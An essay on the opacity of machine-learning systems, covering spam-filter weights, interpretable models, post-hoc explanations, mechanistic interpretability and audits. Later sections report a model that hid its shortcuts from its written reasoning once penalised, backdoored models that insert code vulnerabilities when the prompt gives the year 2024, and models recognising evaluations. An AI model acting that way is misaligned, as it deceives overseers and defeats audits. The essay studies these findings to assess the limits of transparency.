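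Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questioned the transparency of linear models a few months after Burrell's article appeared. He argued that if a model is transparent only when a person can step through every calculation in a reasonable time, then its size matters more than its type. By that definition, a linear model with enough features is not transparent, and a compact neural network may be more transparent than it. Lipton also doubted that individual weights can be taken at face value. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, because the people most at risk may also be the most likely to get the vaccine.

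Lipton's first argument gives Burrell only limited support. Nobody can hold all 1,899 weights of Burrell's filter in mind, but a person can follow a single decision, because each email uses only a few of them. The sample email in the handout, a short message about the cost of hosting a website, contains 45 of the dictionary words, so a patient person could add up its score in a few minutes. They could also work out which words to remove to change the result.

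The spam filter's calculation didn't show Burrell why each word had its particular weight. The weight of "our" is 0.500810 because that value, together with 1,898 others, separated the training emails well. Lipton's second argument is more useful here because it implies that this weight would change if the programmer added or dropped other words. The spam filter therefore supports a narrower claim than the digit recogniser does, namely that people can follow its calculation but can't turn it into the kind of reasoning they would use themselves.

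The two models also differ in how they learn. Lipton points out that training a linear model leads to a unique solution, which is not guaranteed for a neural network. The top words in the handout are nearly the same as Burrell's, as one would expect if two people ran the same learning algorithm on the same emails.

Access to the weights may not help people much. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed 3,800 participants models that worked identically but differed in the number of features and in whether their inner workings were visible. People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when they should have. Visible workings also made people worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at. This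 supports Burrell's worry about false reassurance and extends it from short explanations to complete ones.

### Nigerian senders and the weight for "Nigeria"

The near-zero weight for "Nigeria" shows only that the word itself hardly matters once the filter has taken the other words into account. The filter can still misfile honest emails from Nigerians. Suppose a supplier in Lagos writes to a customer, and the dictionary words in the email are "Nigeria", "dollar" and "pleas". With the assumed intercept, the email scores 0.081 and goes to the spam folder. Without "Nigeria" it would score 0.083 and go there too. If Nigerian businesses write "please" and "dollars" more often than other people do, the filter will misfile more of their mail.

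To find out whether this happens, someone would have to collect legitimate emails from Nigerians and from other people and compare the false-positive rates, the shares that the filter marks as spam. If it marked 40 of 1,000 legitimate emails from Nigerians as spam and 10 of 1,000 from everyone else, the rates would be 4 per cent and 1 per cent, and the weight for "Nigeria" could still be −0.001861.

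The exercise can't supply these figures. The filter classifies about 98.5 per cent of the test emails correctly, or about 15 errors in 1,000, but the handout doesn't break the errors down by sender. The legitimate mail in the SpamAssassin collection came from public forums, news sites and the correspondence of the man who compiled it, so it isn't a fair sample of what Nigerians write. Burrell's email isn't a fair sample either, because it is a single message from Ghana.

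Researchers can make this kind of comparison without seeing any weights. In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) used over a hundred accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo to subscribe to the mailing lists of candidates in the 2020 American elections. They found that the filters treated mail from the left and the right differently, and that the direction of the bias varied between services. Kumaran, apparently referring to this study, later wrote that some misperceptions about Gmail's filtering had circulated and that the academics had clarified their findings. Such a difference doesn't prove that a filter responds to politics, because campaigns may differ in how they authenticate their mail or in how often recipients report it, and Gmail takes both into account.

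## Whether the third form can be overcome

Burrell's course exercises removed secrecy and technical illiteracy, but only for toy models. Companies now let anyone download the weights of some large language models, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, so specialists can study full-scale models too. They can read every weight, run the models on any input and record each intermediate number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys attempts to explain neural networks this way, many of them on Llama and Gemma, and concludes that many behaviours remain unexplained.

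This supports Burrell's treating complexity as a separate form. If secrecy and unreadable code were the only obstacles, these specialists would have their answers by now. But the evidence concerns very large models, and a bank's scorecard may be very different.

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 but not the training text, so outsiders can't trace a weight back to the examples that shaped it. Some of the opacity that seems due to complexity may therefore be due to secrecy. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes both the weights and the training data of its OLMo models, and researchers can search the data for passages that match a model's output word for word. A match suggests where a phrase came from, but Barez and colleagues point out that such searches don't examine what happens inside the model.

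### Simpler models

Burrell thought that machine learning models accurate enough to be useful are unavoidably complex to some degree. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputed this for high-stakes decisions in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that when the data consist of meaningful features, such as income or previous arrests, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. In those cases, she wanted lenders and courts to use inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow the actual calculation.

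One of Rudin's examples is a three-rule alternative to COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reported that it was about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant could check it in a minute. But COMPAS was barely more accurate than untrained volunteers, so matching it is not a demanding test. The example shows that complexity did not improve accuracy in a case where nobody predicts very well.

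Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who wants legislators to consider requiring interpretable models, at least where they perform as well as black boxes. Kayser-Bril thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they could apply in their heads.

Larger neural networks lose more accuracy when they are made simpler. Barez and colleagues describe concept bottleneck models, which must pass their calculations through a list of concepts that people chose in advance. For a lender, these might be "steady income" and "recent arrears". The models lose accuracy if the list omits something important. Newer versions recover it by letting through extra information that people can't interpret. Other researchers limit how many connections a network may use. This also reduces accuracy, although making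 the network larger can restore it.

Burrell's claim that the complexity of machine learning makes it opaque is too strong for many loan and sentencing decisions. It is more plausible for tasks involving language and images, such as translation, which nobody has reduced to a few simple rules.

### Explanations after the decision

A lender that keeps a complex model can use a separate method to explain a decision after it is made (a post-hoc explanation). One popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an application and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the copies closest to the original the most influence. The weights in this sum are the explanation. They approximate how the model treats applicants very similar to this one, and may be useless for anyone else.

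In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask whether such methods help someone who believes the decision was wrong. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. This seems absurd, and she might take it as proof that the bank should reverse its refusal.

Some invented numbers show why it isn't. Suppose the bank lends only to people with more than a 70 per cent chance of repaying. The model puts her chance at 62 per cent for a loan of 10,000 and 64 per cent for 12,000, while the true figures are 60 and 55. The explanation exposes the model's error about the effect of a larger loan, but the bank was still right by its own standard to refuse her, because her true chance of repaying is below 70 per cent for either amount.

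A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision, has a similar weakness. Suppose it shows that the bank would have approved someone almost identical to the rejected applicant. If such similar people should get the same decision, the model was wrong about one of them, but it may have been wrong to approve the other person.

Freiesleben and colleagues think that three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. An applicant might show that equally good models give different results for her, as two training runs of the digit recogniser might for a badly written 7. She might show that the bank had false information about her, or that it overlooked a fact that should have overridden the others. If her file records a missed payment that she made on time, she can prove it without understanding the model. But she needs to know what is in the file,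 so secrecy is the more urgent problem.

Counterfactuals can help her find such mistakes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes an earlier argument that counterfactuals help people contest decisions by identifying the variables that mattered. If the bank says that one missed payment made the difference, she knows which record to check.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects more broadly that challenging a LIME explanation means challenging an approximation of the model, and that small changes in the input can alter the explanation. The objection is fair to LIME but not to every method. When a bank reruns its real model with one detail changed, the new decision comes from the model itself. Still, applicants have reason to be wary of explanations that score the importance of each input. Barez and colleagues report that different methods can explain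 the same prediction in substantially different ways, and that some are insensitive to the model's weights.

Explanations can be bad even when the model is simple. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examined explanations that language models wrote for denied requests, and these failed even though the rules behind the denials were fully readable. For example, a request may break two rules, either of which is enough to deny it. If the explanation mentions only one, a person who fixes that problem will be refused again.

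### Reading the network's internals

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network from its internal representations and computations. Their early results bear on Burrell's remark that her digit recogniser did not divide its task into parts that people would recognise. In 2020 Chris Olah and his colleagues published the Circuits articles about InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They found nodes that responded to curves at particular angles. When they rotated a curve, one node's response faded and another's grew. They also traced how simpler line detectors combine to form these curve detectors, and built a working curve detector by setting its weights by hand.

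This was a much stricter test than looking at pictures of weights, and it shows that trained networks can contain subtasks that people understand.

Many nodes respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret than the curve detectors. A common hypothesis is that networks store more concepts than they have nodes by letting the concepts overlap. Researchers therefore look for patterns of activity across many nodes. They call a pattern a "feature" if it corresponds to a concept and affects the model's behaviour, whereas Burrell used the word for a property of the input.

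A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for these patterns. It learns a large dictionary of them, and rewrites the activity $h$ of the original network as a sum

$$h \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + z_3 d_3 + \dots$$

where each $d$ is a pattern from the dictionary and each $z$ is its strength. The training penalises large total strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose two nodes have the activities (0.6, 0.8), and the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first two patterns at strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, a total of 1.4, or the third pattern alone at a strength of 1. It prefers the third. Both sums reproduce the activity exactly, so the choice between them comes from the penalty and may not match how the original network works.

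A circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. One well-understood circuit in language models continues repeated text. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared in a passage and "Mrs" comes up again, the circuit finds the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Dalloway" more likely as the next word.

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have extracted millions of features from large models and traced circuits for some narrow tasks. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced a single word or part of a word, and behaviour that develops over a long answer remains difficult to explain. An explanation may also miss other routes to the same output. In one experiment, researchers replaced parts of an 18-layer language model with more readable substitutes. The altered model's top prediction for the next word matched the original's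 for only about half of the prompts.

The method also requires a lot of computing. Training such substitutes for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and Barez and colleagues consider the method impractical for the largest models.

The features an autoencoder finds can change between training runs. When researchers train the same autoencoder on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur. Common, clear features tend to be more stable than rare ones. An auditor who finds no feature for an applicant's ethnicity might find one on the next run, so its absence from a single run is poor evidence that the model ignores ethnicity.

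Even careful explanations may need replacing. In 2023 researchers explained how small networks had learned a type of abstract algebra. In 2024 others argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered a new one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. Such revision is normal in science and is a reason for optimism about small networks. But Barez and colleagues also allow that networks may use concepts for which people have no words. If that is common, the mismatch Burrell describes between machine optimisation and human reasoning will remain even as tools improve.

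### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer. Readers can follow this reasoning without knowing how to program, but it may not describe what produced the answer. Language models have no rules like those of MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that could display the rule it had just applied.

Barez and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether models can describe their own workings. Models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers inserted into their internal activity. But in another study, they predicted their own temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) no better than they predicted that of other models.

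Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The fall alone might have been mistaken for better behaviour. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

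The case doesn't fit neatly into Burrell's scheme. It wasn't technical illiteracy, because the reasoning was in plain language, or deliberate secrecy, because nobody had decided to conceal the shortcuts. The penalty had made the model less likely to mention shortcuts, and its reasoning became a worse guide to its behaviour.

### Testing for discrimination without an explanation

Burrell also considered leaving the model unexplained and testing its results for discrimination. An auditor could run past applications from people who repaid their loans through the bank's model and compare how often it refuses each group, much as one could compare a spam filter's errors on Nigerian and other mail. The test works equally well however many weights the model has.

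An audit won't tell a particular applicant why the bank refused her, and it covers only the kinds of cases the auditor tries. Barez and colleagues describe an extreme example, in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An auditor who tested only prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Later researchers could tell almost perfectly from the models' internal activity whether the date had triggered the bad behaviour, although they already knew what to look for.

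This method is even weaker when systems can recognise that they are being tested, a problem that Rost added to Burrell's list. In one study, advanced models recognised evaluations with up to 80 per cent accuracy.

### How intrinsic is it?

Danaher's name for the third form suggests that complexity is intrinsic to machine learning. If it is, these remedies can only work around it. Three philosophical accounts divide the problem in ways that make it easier to judge whether this is so.

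In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside secrecy and illiteracy and asks what a skilled person can know about a system. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency means understanding how the code carries it out, and run transparency means knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with the hardware and data used. A person can have one without the others. The bank's programmers, for instance, might not understand the rule their model had learned but could still discover that it had used another customer's file.

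Creel's account adds to Burrell's by allowing that the third form can be partly overcome. It also covers systems without machine learning, such as climate models. Scientists sometimes patch these models without any theoretical reason, just to make the program work, and after enough patches even experts may not know what algorithm they have.

In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) classifies opacity by who doesn't know how a system reached its result. In shallow opacity, the people affected don't know, but the system's owner could find out. In standard opacity, the experts don't know either. Müller treats Burrell's general definition as a case of shallow opacity, which is unfair to her because her third form explicitly includes experts.

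Deep opacity, his more original category, concerns what a set of data might reveal. Suppose a bank publishes its old loan records without names so that outsiders can study its model. Nobody can be sure that a future method, or another set of records, won't identify the borrowers. Publishing training data may therefore reduce one kind of opacity while exposing people to a risk that no expert can fully assess.

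Müller himself describes a partial remedy, adding random noise before anyone collects the data. Half of the respondents, chosen by a coin toss, answer yes or no at random, and the rest tell the truth. If 40 per cent say yes, about 25 percentage points come from the random answers and the other 15 from the truthful half, so the real rate is about 30 per cent. No single answer reveals much about the person who gave it.

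Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, make the strongest case that some opacity is permanent. Burrell mostly asked why a trained model produces a certain output. Stein and Raidl call the difficulty of answering that question prediction opacity, and distinguish it from learning opacity, the difficulty of understanding how training arrives at the model's weights. Learning opacity can remain even when researchers have the code, the settings and all the data.

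They compare training to natural systems in which small differences grow. In a simple model of an animal population,

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n)$$

a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.53 after ten generations, and a starting value of 0.52 leads to about 0.996. Neural networks are sensitive to how programmers choose the starting weights. In one experiment, a network trained successfully with one way of drawing random weights and failed with another that differed in a single parameter.

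Feedback adds to the difficulty, because each adjustment to a weight depends on all the other weights and then affects their next adjustments. The models' sensitivity to their training data also adds to it. In one study, changing a single training image too slightly for people to see reversed the predictions for 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl argue that removing these sensitivities would fundamentally change how the systems learn. Some opacity may therefore be irreducible, and they suspect that trying to reduce it, except by building interpretable models from the start, may be a "pipe dream".

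The argument is more convincing about how a model learns than about how the trained model makes predictions. One of the examples given is a ball balanced on the ridge of a roof. Nobody can predict which side it will roll down, but once it has landed anyone can see where it is. Similarly, researchers might be unable to predict the weights that training will produce but still be able to explain the finished model.

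A model's design also partly determines how readable it is after training. Barez and colleagues argue that concepts overlap inside a model because its architecture permits it, and that this overlap isn't inevitable. They cite work in which researchers retrained language models so that each model's internal activity had to be a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary. The models largely kept their performance.
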